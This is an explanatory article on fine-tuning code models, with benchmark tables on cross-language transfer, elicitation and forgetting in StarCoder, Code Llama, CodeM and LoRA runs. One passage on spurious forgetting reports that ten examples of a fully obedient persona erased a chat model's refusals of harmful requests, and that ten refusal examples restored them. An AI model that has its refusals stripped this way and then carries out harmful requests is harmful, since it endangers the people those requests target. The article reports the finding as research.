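# Fine-Tuning Code Models: Harm from Low-Quality Code, and Whether Gains Come from Capability Already There

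## What fine-tuning changes in a code model, and how gains and losses are measured

A code model is a large language model trained on source code, usually mixed with ordinary text. It can generate a program from a comment or complete a partly written one. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large collection of files, which is slow and expensive. They then train it further on a smaller, deliberately chosen set, such as code in one programming language, one company's code, or programs that the model itself generated. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less computation. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that pretraining StarCoderBase, an open code model with 15 billion parameters, on about 800 GB of code took three weeks on 512 A100 processors. Several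 groups have since fine-tuned it with a few days of processor time.

Fine-tuning on low-quality code, or on code in a single language, could damage what the model could already do, especially in other languages. When a fine-tuned model scores higher, the source of the improvement is also unclear. The new data may have supplied the ability, or the model may have had it since pretraining without showing it in its output.

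### Pretraining and the kinds of further training

Before pretraining, software cuts every file into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or a symbol. At each position in a file the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which really comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training tries to make small is the next-token loss, which *PretrainRL* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

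L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a file, θ is the model's parameters, and training averages the sum over the whole collection. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss does not measure whether the code runs. If thousands of programmers make the same mistake, it is a likely continuation, and predicting it lowers the loss just as predicting correct code does.

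Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer requests. If a prompt reads like an exercise, the model may write a second exercise instead of a solution.

Continued pretraining is the form of further training closest to pretraining, with the same loss but different files. *ChronoLLM* (2025) describes continued pretraining on a physics simulator's documentation, example scripts and user queries. Trainers can mix in some of the original pretraining data to protect older abilities, which is called replay. But as *ChronoLLM* points out, most open models are released with their weights but not their training data, so outsiders often have nothing to replay. Developers that have the original data can use replay. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage of this kind, called mid-training, in which replayed pretraining data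 makes up 20% of the tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a request x and a good answer y. The loss is again a negative log probability, −log p(y | x), but it now measures how well the model predicts the answer given the request. People or a stronger model supply the answers, and the model learns to imitate them. With enough training, a base model becomes an instruction-tuned model, which can answer requests in addition to continuing text.

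Reinforcement learning needs no answer to copy. The model generates its own attempts at a problem, something scores each attempt, and training shifts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) states the aim as maximising the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r(o)]

where o is an output sampled from the model and r(o) is its score. For code the score can come from running tests, say 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it does not. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which teaches form, with reinforcement learning in which a program is the judge. The method has an obvious weak point. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same score, and the problem gives the training nothing to prefer.

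### How unequal the languages are

Most open code models get their pretraining data from GitHub, the largest host of public code. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Stack* how they assembled the collection used to train StarCoderBase. They took the names of about 221 million repositories from GitHub's public event records and downloaded 137 million of them. Those repositories held about 52 billion files, of which only about a tenth were unique. The team then kept the files under permissive licences and removed near-copies, which made up more than half of the remaining volume.

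The amount of training code varies widely by language. Cassano and colleagues count 64 GB of Python in The Stack after deduplication, but only around 1 GB of OCaml and 0.5 GB of Scheme and Racket together. Because the loss is summed over tokens, pretraining weights the languages in these proportions unless the trainers reweight them.

Low-resource languages, such as OCaml, have little public code to train on. More scraping would not help much, because The Stack already included the permissively licensed code on GitHub as of 2022. Its successor covers 619 languages, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that a recent model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, trained on 600 billion tokens of whole-repository code in 370 languages. But covering more languages does not make their shares of the data more equal. No-resource languages,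 such as Gleam and MoonBit, are almost absent from the pretraining data of the models that researchers have tested on them.

The amount of training data in a language only partly explains how well a model writes it. Languages differ in syntax and in the names of their library functions, but they share loops, recursion and sorting algorithms. A model trained on little OCaml has still been trained on many Python implementations of the same algorithms. When it fails at an OCaml problem, it may lack the algorithm, or only the syntax and library functions needed to write it in OCaml.

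### Four faults under one name

"Low-quality code" can mean code that is wrong, insecure or badly written, among other things. Wrong code runs but returns an incorrect result, such as a function that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list but looks at the odd positions instead. Insecure code can return the right result and still let an attacker in. For example, a login function that pastes the user's name straight into a database query works for ordinary users, but an attacker can enter a database command instead of a name. Badly written code is correct but hard to read or maintain, with variables called a1 and a2 and the same ten lines copied into four places.

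The last kind is text that is hardly code, such as tables of numbers or machine-generated lines saved with a programming language's file extension. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, filtered out such files when they built Codex, an early OpenAI code model. They dropped files that looked auto-generated, had lines averaging over 100 characters or any line over 1,000, or contained few letters and digits. These filters cut 179 GB of Python to 159 GB, but a tidy file with a bug or a security hole would pass them all.

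One file can have several of these faults, but there is no reason to expect each to do the same damage. Wrong code pairs a request with a program that does not fulfil it. Badly written code fulfils the request but in a poor style, while a table of numbers contains no request and no program. Some of the effects are also harder to detect than others. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that tests of correctness do not measure vulnerability, maintainability or readability. A model could therefore learn to write insecure code from its training data while its test scores stayed the same.

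### One set of problems in many languages

The standard test for small code models is HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with Codex. It has 164 Python programming problems. For each one, the model sees the first line of a function and a comment explaining what the function should do, and has to write the rest. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, an average of 7.7. One problem asks for the number of vowels in a word, where "y" counts as a vowel when it comes last. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published exercises are easy to find. They used tests instead of comparing each program with a reference solution because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

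HumanEval alone could not show whether training on Python harms a model's Lua, because its problems are in Python. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison possible by translating the problems into 18 more languages, using a small compiler of about 200 lines for each. The compilers can be this short because they translate only the function's first line, the comment, the tests and, where the language needs them, the types, and leave the solution to the model. Most of the tests just state that a simple input should give a simple output, which is easy to translate. The software also adapts the wording of the comments, so that a Python "list" becomes a "vector" in C++. A handful of problems do not translate into strictly typed languages such as C++ and Rust. The rest are the same in each language, so researchers can fine-tune a model on one language and look for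 losses in another without worrying that the second set of problems is harder.

HumanEval's tests let some wrong programs through. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the same problems, nearly all scores fell. The benchmark has also become too easy for strong models, many of which scored above 90% by the time of the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). It can still measure changes in small research models, and *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) uses it for this purpose. Its problems are short, self-contained functions originally written for Python, so a good score on an OCaml translation is evidence of basic programming ability in OCaml, but little evidence of ability to handle large projects or write idiomatic code.

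### Why one attempt is not enough

A code model writes a program by sampling each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a correct program once and a faulty one the next time. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem.

To estimate it, they generate a larger number n of programs, count the c correct ones, and calculate

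pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction has a direct reading. Of all the groups of k programs that one could pick from the n samples, it is the share that contains only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If 5 of 50 sampled programs are correct, the formula gives 1 − 45/50, or 10%, for k = 1 and 1 − C(45, 10)/C(50, 10), or about 69%, for k = 10. So a model that fails nine times out of ten on the first try will, more often than not, succeed at least once in ten tries. Computing 1 − 0.9¹⁰ from the 10% figure gives only 65%. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average.

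Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger k. Suppose one model solves the same tenth of the problems in every sample and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in 5 of 50 samples. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but the first model's pass@10 is still 10%, while the second's is 69%.

A low first-try score is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters, and the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved it with a probability of 0.005 per sample. At that rate, a few samples would probably all fail, but 100 samples have about a 39% chance of including a correct program.

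When k is high and the tests are loose, a wrong program may pass by luck. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, also affects the score. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison before and after fine-tuning at a single temperature can therefore reflect a change in variety as well as any change in skill.

### Elicitation, teaching and forgetting

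Suppose a model's first-try score in OCaml rises from 10% to 40% after fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Elicitation brings out a latent capability, which the model gained in pretraining but does not show in its ordinary output. Teaching adds an ability or knowledge that the model lacked.

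Their illustration of elicitation is the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be answered truthfully with "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". A single example can show the model which sort of reply is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic. The clearest case of teaching in code would be a library function whose name never appeared in the pretraining data. The model would have to learn that name, because more sampling is very unlikely to produce it.

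A few examples and little computing power may be enough to bring out a latent capability, and Donoway and colleagues point out that this is also true for people with bad intentions. Teaching a new capability takes more data. Scores alone don't show which of the two happened, because a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same scores before training. Measuring pass@k before training gives a partial check, and researchers have used pass@k curves to argue over what reinforcement learning adds. If the starting model already solved most of the problems in at least one sample each, fine-tuning has mainly made rare successes common. If it never solved them, it is more plausible that fine-tuning taught the model something new, although a different prompt might still have drawn out a solution.

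Elicitation and teaching are best understood as the ends of a scale. A model trained on 1 GB of OCaml has had a few examples each of many constructions, enough to produce them occasionally but not enough to get them right. Training on more OCaml strengthens that partial ability. One fine-tuning run can also do both. Donoway and colleagues observe that many tasks combine a format, which a model picks up quickly, with a capability that may need far more data. The MultiPL-E paper describes a format problem in a model called InCoder. Prompted with only the first line of a function for the mean, it went on to generate functions for the variance, the standard deviation and several others. Early in a run, training might do little except make such a model stop in the right place, while later examples could add library functions that were missing from its earlier training data. Donoway and colleagues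 propose a measure of what training adds, called excess description length and expressed in bits.

A drop in score also may not mean that the model has lost a capability. Forgetting here means that a model performs worse, after further training, on something it did before. It can be detected by running the same tests before and after that training, including tests in languages that the new data left out. A model fine-tuned on Python might begin to answer Lua prompts in Python. Its Lua score would then drop to zero, which would count as forgetting even if a clearer prompt could get the model to write Lua again.

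## Training on one language and testing on the others: StarCoder and CodeM

In 2023 BigCode, an open research collaboration, released a code model in two versions. The team pretrained StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens in more than 80 languages, then trained it further on Python alone to produce StarCoder. The paper *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) tests both versions on HumanEval and its MultiPL-E translations, and its table shows how the Python training affected performance in the other languages.

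### Two more passes over the Python files

The further training was continued pretraining on only Python files. It ran to 35 billion tokens, about two passes over the Python part of the pretraining collection, and added 3.5% to the total training time. StarCoderBase had already trained on all of these files, about four times by the proportions the team gives. The team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, to a sixth of its pretraining peak.

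The table gives pass@1 in per cent, with the amount of code in each language that StarCoderBase trained on.

| Language | Training code (GB) | StarCoderBase | StarCoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 86.94 | 28.53 | 30.22 | +1.69 |
| JavaScript | 64.71 | 31.70 | 30.79 | −0.91 |
| PHP | 60.89 | 26.75 | 26.08 | −0.67 |
| Python | 60.40 | 30.35 | 33.57 | +3.22 |
| C++ | 48.92 | 30.56 | 31.55 | +0.99 |
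| C# | 44.66 | 20.56 | 21.01 | +0.45 |
| TypeScript | 26.52 | 32.15 | 32.29 | +0.14 |
| Go | 23.78 | 21.47 | 17.61 | −3.86 |
| Rust | 9.11 | 24.46 | 21.84 | −2.62 |
| Ruby | 6.81 | 17.25 | 1.24 | −16.01 |
| Scala | 4.69 | 28.79 | 27.61 | −1.18 |
| Bash | 3.09 | 11.02 | 10.46 | −0.56 |
| Lua | 2.87 | 26.61 | 23.89 | −2.72 |
| Perl | 2.23 | 16.32 | 17.34 | +1.02 |
| Julia | 1.31 | 21.09 | 23.02 | +1.93 |
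| R | 0.30 | 10.18 | 15.50 | +5.32 |
| Racket | 0.03 | 11.77 | 0.07 | −11.70 |
| D | none | 10.01 | 13.57 | +3.56 |
| Swift | none | 16.74 | 22.74 | +6.00 |

Apart from Python, scores rose on nine languages and fell on nine. Ruby and Racket scores fell almost to zero, and scores on the other 16 languages rose by half a point on average. Li and colleagues say that StarCoder is still competitive on most languages and that they "can only speculate" about what caused the gains outside Python.

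### How large a change has to be

MultiPL-E leaves out three HumanEval problems that do not fit its format, so each score in the table rests on about 161 problems. One can treat them as a random draw from all the similar problems that somebody might have written. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

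Here p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For a model that solves 30% of 161 problems, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, and for one that solves 10% it is 2.4. Li and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, which makes the score on these problems precise but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of problems. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports error margins next to its MultiPL-E scores. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 52.8% in C++, with a margin of plus or minus 7.7 points, or about two standard errors.

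A before-and-after comparison involves two such scores. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 5 points when both scores are near 30%. The real figure is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same problems and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

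Even by the cautious measure, Ruby fell by about five standard errors and Racket by about four and a half. No other change in the table reaches one and a half, so the gains in R and Swift could be noise, and the losses in Go, Rust and Lua are weak evidence of even mild forgetting. The Python gain is also too small to stand out on its own, but it is more believable because StarCoder improved on two other Python tests, from 49.0% to 52.7% on MBPP, a set of basic problems, and from 23.8% to 26.0% on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems.

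This formula leaves out another source of noise. Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase at intervals during pretraining and found that its R score dropped significantly between 800 billion and a trillion tokens. To find out why, they read the R programs it wrote at several stages. Its success rate on individual problems went up and down between stages with no visible pattern, rather than falling steadily on the harder ones, and the failures came from small slips, such as forgetting to take an absolute value when computing a greatest common divisor. The "before" score of 10.18% in R may simply come from a low point in training, and almost any further training might have moved it back up.

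Swift and D are unusual cases because StarCoderBase was trained on no files in either language. The team left Swift out by mistake, and The Stack had less than 2 MB of D because D files were wrongly labelled as other languages. The model could still write some Swift, probably because of what *Multilingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2023) calls data spillover, where files in one language often contain pieces of another. StarCoderBase also trained on 75 GB of Markdown, the format of most software documentation, which often includes code examples. The extra Python training can hardly have added much Swift, so if the 6-point gain is real, it came from the model making better use of the Swift it already knew.

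### Ruby and Racket

Li and colleagues do not discuss the two collapses, and nobody seems to have published an explanation since. The Python training may have overwritten what the model had learned about Ruby and Racket. Or it may have changed how the model writes its output, so that it switches to Python or stops in the wrong place when prompted in either language. Reading the failed programs would probably show which explanation is right.

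The scores fit lost knowledge poorly. If Python training eroded whatever the model had practised least, the rarest languages should all have suffered. StarCoderBase had trained on more Ruby than Lua, Perl, Julia and R combined, yet none of those four fell by as much as 3 points. Ruby's new score of 1.24% is also exactly what a model would get if it solved two of the 161 problems in every sample and never solved the other 159. A model that had merely become weaker at Ruby would more likely succeed occasionally on many problems. This is only a hint, because the paper gives only averages.

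Models that other developers built on StarCoder provide better evidence for Racket. BigCode's *Big Code Models Leaderboard*, last updated in November 2023, lists StarCoder at the same 0.07% in Racket, but WizardCoder-15B at 13.39% and OctoCoder at 10.61%, both instruction-tuned from StarCoder. The leaderboard team tested all three with the same Racket prompts. The later training sets may have contained a little Racket, but it is unlikely that both rebuilt from nothing the ability StarCoder had gained in pretraining. That ability was probably still in the parameters, and StarCoder had stopped producing Racket in a form that passes the tests. The leaderboard has no Ruby column, so Ruby can't be checked this way.

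A model writing Ruby could plausibly drift into Python, since function definitions in both languages begin with "def" and comments with "#". This seems less likely in Racket, whose programs consist of nested parentheses, so the two collapses may have different causes.

### Other models trained further on Python

Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) at Meta ran a similar experiment on a larger scale in *Code Llama*. They trained the general-purpose Llama 2 models on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. For a Python version they added 100 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as StarCoder got. Only 75% of these were Python, while 10% were code in all languages and 15% were ordinary text, much of it about programming. The mixture therefore contained a good deal of replay.

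Python scores on HumanEval rose by 4.3 to 8.3 points, depending on model size. The average over six other languages hardly changed.

| Model size | Code Llama, six other languages | Code Llama – Python, the same six |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| 13B | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| 34B | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| 70B | 45.3 | 45.0 |

The four model sizes provide a check that StarCoder lacks, because a real effect on one language should recur across sizes. TypeScript scores fell by 9.4 points at 7B but rose by 5.6 points at 13B. PHP scores rose by 8.1 points at 7B and fell slightly at 13B and 34B. Rozière and colleagues generated only one answer per problem for this table, which adds to the noise. They conclude that the two versions are comparable.

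Their six languages don't include Ruby or Racket. BigCode tested the three smaller sizes in Racket and found no collapse. Scores fell from 11.9% to 9.0% at 7B, from 13.6% to 12.5% at 13B and from 16.9% to 13.2% at 34B. Lua scores also fell at all three sizes, by 4.2, 1.4 and 5.6 points. Each drop is within the noise, but because all six scores fell, a small real loss in the less common languages is plausible, even with a quarter of the mixture set aside for other material.

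Near-zero scores on the leaderboard can also be misleading. The 7B Python model scores 1.08% in PHP there, but 32.3% in Meta's own table. Both teams used translated HumanEval problems. Their sampling settings differed, but that does not normally cause such a large gap. Some detail of how the software prompts the model or cuts off its answer must be responsible. Anyone who saw only the leaderboard would think that Python training had made the model almost unable to write PHP.

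Further Python training seems to have done more damage to CodeGen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from Salesforce. The company released a multilingual version and a version trained further on Python. On the leaderboard, the Python version scores 4.4 points higher in Python and lower in all eleven other languages. Java, JavaScript, C++ and PHP lost between 3 and 7 points. Lua fell from 23.4% to 6.8%, Julia from 19.1% to 4.7%, Rust from 21.8% to 7.8% and Swift from 16.6% to 1.7%. The drops are so large and affect so many languages that chance is not a plausible explanation. Further Python training can therefore do broad harm, which StarCoder and Code Llama mostly avoided. We can't tell from the leaderboard whether the amount of Python, the learning rate or the lack of replay made the difference.

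### Nine thousand exercises in each of eight languages

StarCoder's extra training used raw files. A few months later, a group mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei ran the same kind of test with instruction tuning and got much more positive results (Zan, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Can Programming Languages Boost Each Other via Instruction Tuning?*). They made about 9,000 exercises in each of eight languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, C, C++, Java, Go and HTML. They started with Python-related exercises from a public collection and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them as harder exercises in the target language. Because HTML is so different from the others, they had GPT-3.5 write entirely new exercises for it. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter StarCoder on each set separately, producing eight models called CodeM, and trained a ninth on a mixture of the same total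 size.

Each model generated one answer to each problem in seven versions of HumanEval. The table shows pass@1 in per cent, with a row for each training language and a column for each test language.

| Trained on | Python | JavaScript | TypeScript | C | C++ | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26.83 | 24.39 | 28.57 | 24.69 | 25.61 | 23.17 | 24.39 |
| Python | 38.41 | 34.76 | 33.54 | 29.01 | 34.15 | 37.20 | 27.44 |
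| JavaScript | 37.20 | 40.24 | 40.37 | 27.78 | 32.93 | 34.76 | 26.22 |
| TypeScript | 33.54 | 37.80 | 37.27 | 30.25 | 30.49 | 28.05 | 25.61 |
| C | 39.63 | 37.20 | 32.30 | 32.10 | 35.37 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| C++ | 34.57 | 35.37 | 32.30 | 34.57 | 39.02 | 37.20 | 28.05 |
| Java | 35.37 | 33.54 | 32.30 | 29.63 | 31.10 | 37.80 | 27.44 |
| Go | 35.98 | 33.54 | 31.68 | 30.25 | 34.15 | 35.98 | 32.32 |
| HTML | 31.71 | 33.54 | 32.30 | 25.93 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 28.05 |
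| Mixture | 43.29 | 37.20 | 37.89 | 32.10 | 37.80 | 39.63 | 29.27 |

No score fell. The most surprising result is that the Java score rose from 23.17% to 38.41% after training on HTML. That is one problem out of 164 better than the score after training on Java. The gain over the starting model is 25 problems, about three standard errors by the cautious measure, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

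HTML exercises cannot have taught the model Java. HTML is a markup language that labels parts of a web page as headings, paragraphs, links or tables. It has no variables, loops or functions, and none of Java's types or library names. The table has no HTML column because HumanEval cannot be translated into HTML. Web pages often contain some JavaScript, so a few of the exercises may have included it. That might help explain the 9-point gain in JavaScript, but it would not have taught the model Java.

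The exercises did give the starting model, a base model, practice in answering requests, which it had lacked. Every exercise, whatever its language, pairs a request with one complete answer, and the test prompts used almost the same template. A model that has learned this pattern from web-page exercises can apply it to a request for Java, using the Java it learned in pretraining. Java was the largest programming language in the StarCoder training data, at 87 GB, yet the starting model's Java score was the lowest of the seven, so something other than a shortage of Java was probably holding it down. Zan and colleagues conjecture that instruction tuning mainly unlocks "the model's inherent potential" and adds little new knowledge.

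Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. The Code Llama paper lists the larger StarCoder at 33.6% on the Python HumanEval, and the same model with a different prompt (labelled "prompted") at 40.8%.

The rest of the table allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain has this source. Averaged over the seven tested languages, training on the language itself adds 11.4 points, training on some other language adds 7.4, and training on HTML alone adds 5.9. So roughly half of the improvement seems to require no programming content in the exercises. Other programming languages add more than HTML does, especially when they are related to the tested language. JavaScript exercises helped TypeScript more than TypeScript exercises did, and C++ exercises helped C more than C exercises did. Training on the tested language itself usually adds a little more. The clearest case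 is Go, where Go exercises added 7.9 points and no other single language added more than 4.3.

These estimates come from one training run per language, and a second run might reorder the smaller differences. The inference that abilities not taught by the exercises were already in the model is firmer, because after fine-tuning on HTML, the model's ability to write Java could only have come from its earlier training.

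Zan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder on 108,000 Python exercises. They report that its score rose from 32.93% to 64.63% in Python, from 30.22% to 48.17% in Java and from 17.61% to 34.76% in Go. The gains outside Python are less certain because the "before" scores apparently come from a different test. In Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C++ and Go, they match to the second decimal the scores that Li and colleagues had published for StarCoder, using MultiPL-E's prompts and 200 samples per problem. Zan and colleagues seem to have reused those scores, so the gains combine the effect of training with the effect of changing the test. In Go, the 15B model's "before" score is lower than the 7B model's, which suggests that the effect of the test is not small.

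### Libraries that the exercises left out

A result from Microsoft Research suggests the same within a single language. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small Python model with 1.3 billion parameters on selected web code and synthetic textbooks. They then fine-tuned it on about 880,000 short exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. The fine-tuned model, phi-1, scored 50.6% on HumanEval, up from 29% before fine-tuning.

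The exercises used only basic Python libraries, and never Pygame, a library for writing games, or Tkinter, a library for building windows and buttons. The fine-tuned model, phi-1, was still better than the starting model at using both. Asked for a program that moves a ball around a window, the starting model wrote Pygame calls with correct syntax that had little to do with the task, while phi-1 used the right calls to update and draw the ball. On a Tkinter task, the starting model made up meaningless function calls, while phi-1 built the window and its buttons correctly but miscopied one piece of text. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise and consolidate knowledge from pretraining.

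The names of Pygame's functions must have come from pretraining, as the Java did in Zan's experiment. But the evidence is a handful of worked examples that the researchers picked, with no benchmark, so it doesn't show how often the improvement occurs.

Phi-1's scores also suggest what happens when pretraining has not covered a language. BigCode's leaderboard lists it as a one-language model, with scores of 51% in Python, 10.8% in Java and 0.6% in Julia. The 7B model that Zan and colleagues trained on HTML scores far lower than phi-1 in Python but more than three times as high in Java.

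### Starting from a model that already follows instructions

If much of the benefit across languages comes from learning to answer requests, it should shrink when the starting model can already do that. The results of *Parallel-SFT*, a study from Meta and MIT, fit this expectation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta had already instruction-tuned, and trained it with reinforcement learning on competition problems in one language at a time. They then tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in the tested language brought steady gains, but training in any of ten other languages brought, on average, little improvement and sometimes a decline. The results were much the same when the researchers started from the base model and did the instruction tuning themselves.

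Unlike CodeM, this study used reinforcement learning and problems much harder than HumanEval's, and it trained a different model, so the comparison doesn't prove that answer format explains the earlier gains. But it shows that a code model's improvement in one language doesn't automatically transfer to another.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the model stores equivalent programs in different languages too separately. People discuss the same subjects in every natural language, and many documents contain a text next to its translation. But code files rarely contain the same program in two languages, and programmers use different languages for different jobs, so a Python training script seldom has a Ruby counterpart. To create matching programs, the group took 3,111 problems with Python solutions, had a larger model translate the solutions into seven other languages, and kept only translations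 that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned the base model on a mixture that included 142,000 of these programs before starting the reinforcement learning.

In one version of the mixture, every problem appeared in all eight languages. A second version also covered all eight, but each problem appeared in only one. A third contained a single language. After reinforcement learning in C++, the model trained on parallel solutions outperformed the other two in Go, PHP and Ruby, none of which was in the mixture. The model trained on eight languages without parallel solutions came second, and the single-language model came last. After reinforcement learning in Python, the parallel version did better in some languages than a model trained on those languages directly. Equivalent programs also had more similar internal representations after parallel training, even in languages that the mixture lacked,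 which is consistent with the explanation.

Transfer can be easier when the task is to judge code rather than write it. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) tested whether models could tell if two programs do the same thing. Models fine-tuned on pairs of Python programs also improved at comparing Python programs with Java or C++ programs, and the models that started out worst improved most. This is an easier test than writing a whole program in another language, because one program in each pair was still in Python.

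*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a set of models on one company's code lowered their scores on general programming problems. Their scores on predicting a program's inputs or outputs also fell, by about 6% on average, but their translation from Java to C# improved on average.

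## How much a code model forgets under different training methods

Extra training on Python lowered CodeGen2.5's scores in eleven other languages, but similar training did little damage to StarCoder and Code Llama outside one or two languages. How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the training data.

### Why narrow data lowers other scores

When a model is fine-tuned on Python functions alone, each training step shifts its parameters to reduce the loss on a few Python examples. The loss includes no Lua, so it doesn't rise when a shift ruins the model's Lua. The model also has no separate parameters for Lua. The same weights process a comment asking for the sum of a list whether the function that follows is in Lua or Python. During pretraining, Lua files appeared regularly and corrected any drift, but nothing corrects it during this fine-tuning.

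Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, work out the effect for one layer of a simple network. For a single training step on n new examples, their result takes this form:

Δh_old = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_old) δ_b

Here k_old is the list of numbers that represents an old input, h_old is the layer's output for it, and k_b represents the b-th new input. δ_b is the direction in which that new example's loss rises, and η is the learning rate. The product k_b · k_old measures how much the two inputs have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product is zero and the old output doesn't change, but if they are nearly the same, the old output moves almost as far as the new one, even though the step used no old examples.

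### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

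To test whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to 96%, even when the model had already completed the full training run on the new people. The retraining questions did not contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept those facts. They call this spurious forgetting. They saw the same pattern in a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. Training on ten examples of a new, fully obedient persona cut the model's safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%.

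Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. They pretrained a model on two groups of facts, A and B, and fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. When the new answers resembled those in both groups, recall of both declined slowly without collapsing.

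Their explanation has two parts. First, all the new examples initially push the model towards the same region of answers. Because old and new inputs have a lot in common, this moves all the old representations together. The facts in A remain distinct from one another, but the model now favours answers of the B kind. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this common shift becomes a hindrance, and further training reverses it. Second, each new fact makes small changes to the old ones, which accumulate and are not reversed. Subtracting the common shift from a trained model removed the collapse, which is good evidence that the shift caused it.

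Both studies mainly used invented biographies, so applying this to code is a guess, though a natural one. A Python-only training set concentrates its answers in one region, as the B-like facts do. If the comparison holds, a sudden collapse in another language, like StarCoder's in Ruby and Racket, would more likely mean that the knowledge is hidden, while a slow decline across many languages would more likely mean that it is really lost.

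### LoRA and full fine-tuning on Python

If forgetting comes from moving shared weights, limiting how they can move might reduce it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this by freezing each weight matrix W and training a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, A is r × k, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is usually small. Many matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are 4,096 × 4,096, so each has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, they have 12.5% as many. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

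People mostly chose LoRA because it saves memory. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested how it affects learning and forgetting. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code in two ways: continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of the Python files collected for StarCoder, and instruction tuning on about 110,000 programming questions with answers (73 million tokens) for up to 16 passes. In each case they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for a good learning rate for each method.

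HumanEval measured the gain in coding ability, and the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge measured forgetting. These three are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, on which random guessing would average about 33%. The table gives both results as percentages.

| Training | Method | HumanEval | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files, 20 billion tokens | Full | 26.3 | 54.5 |
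| | LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 |
| | LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 |
| Questions and answers, 4 passes | Full | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
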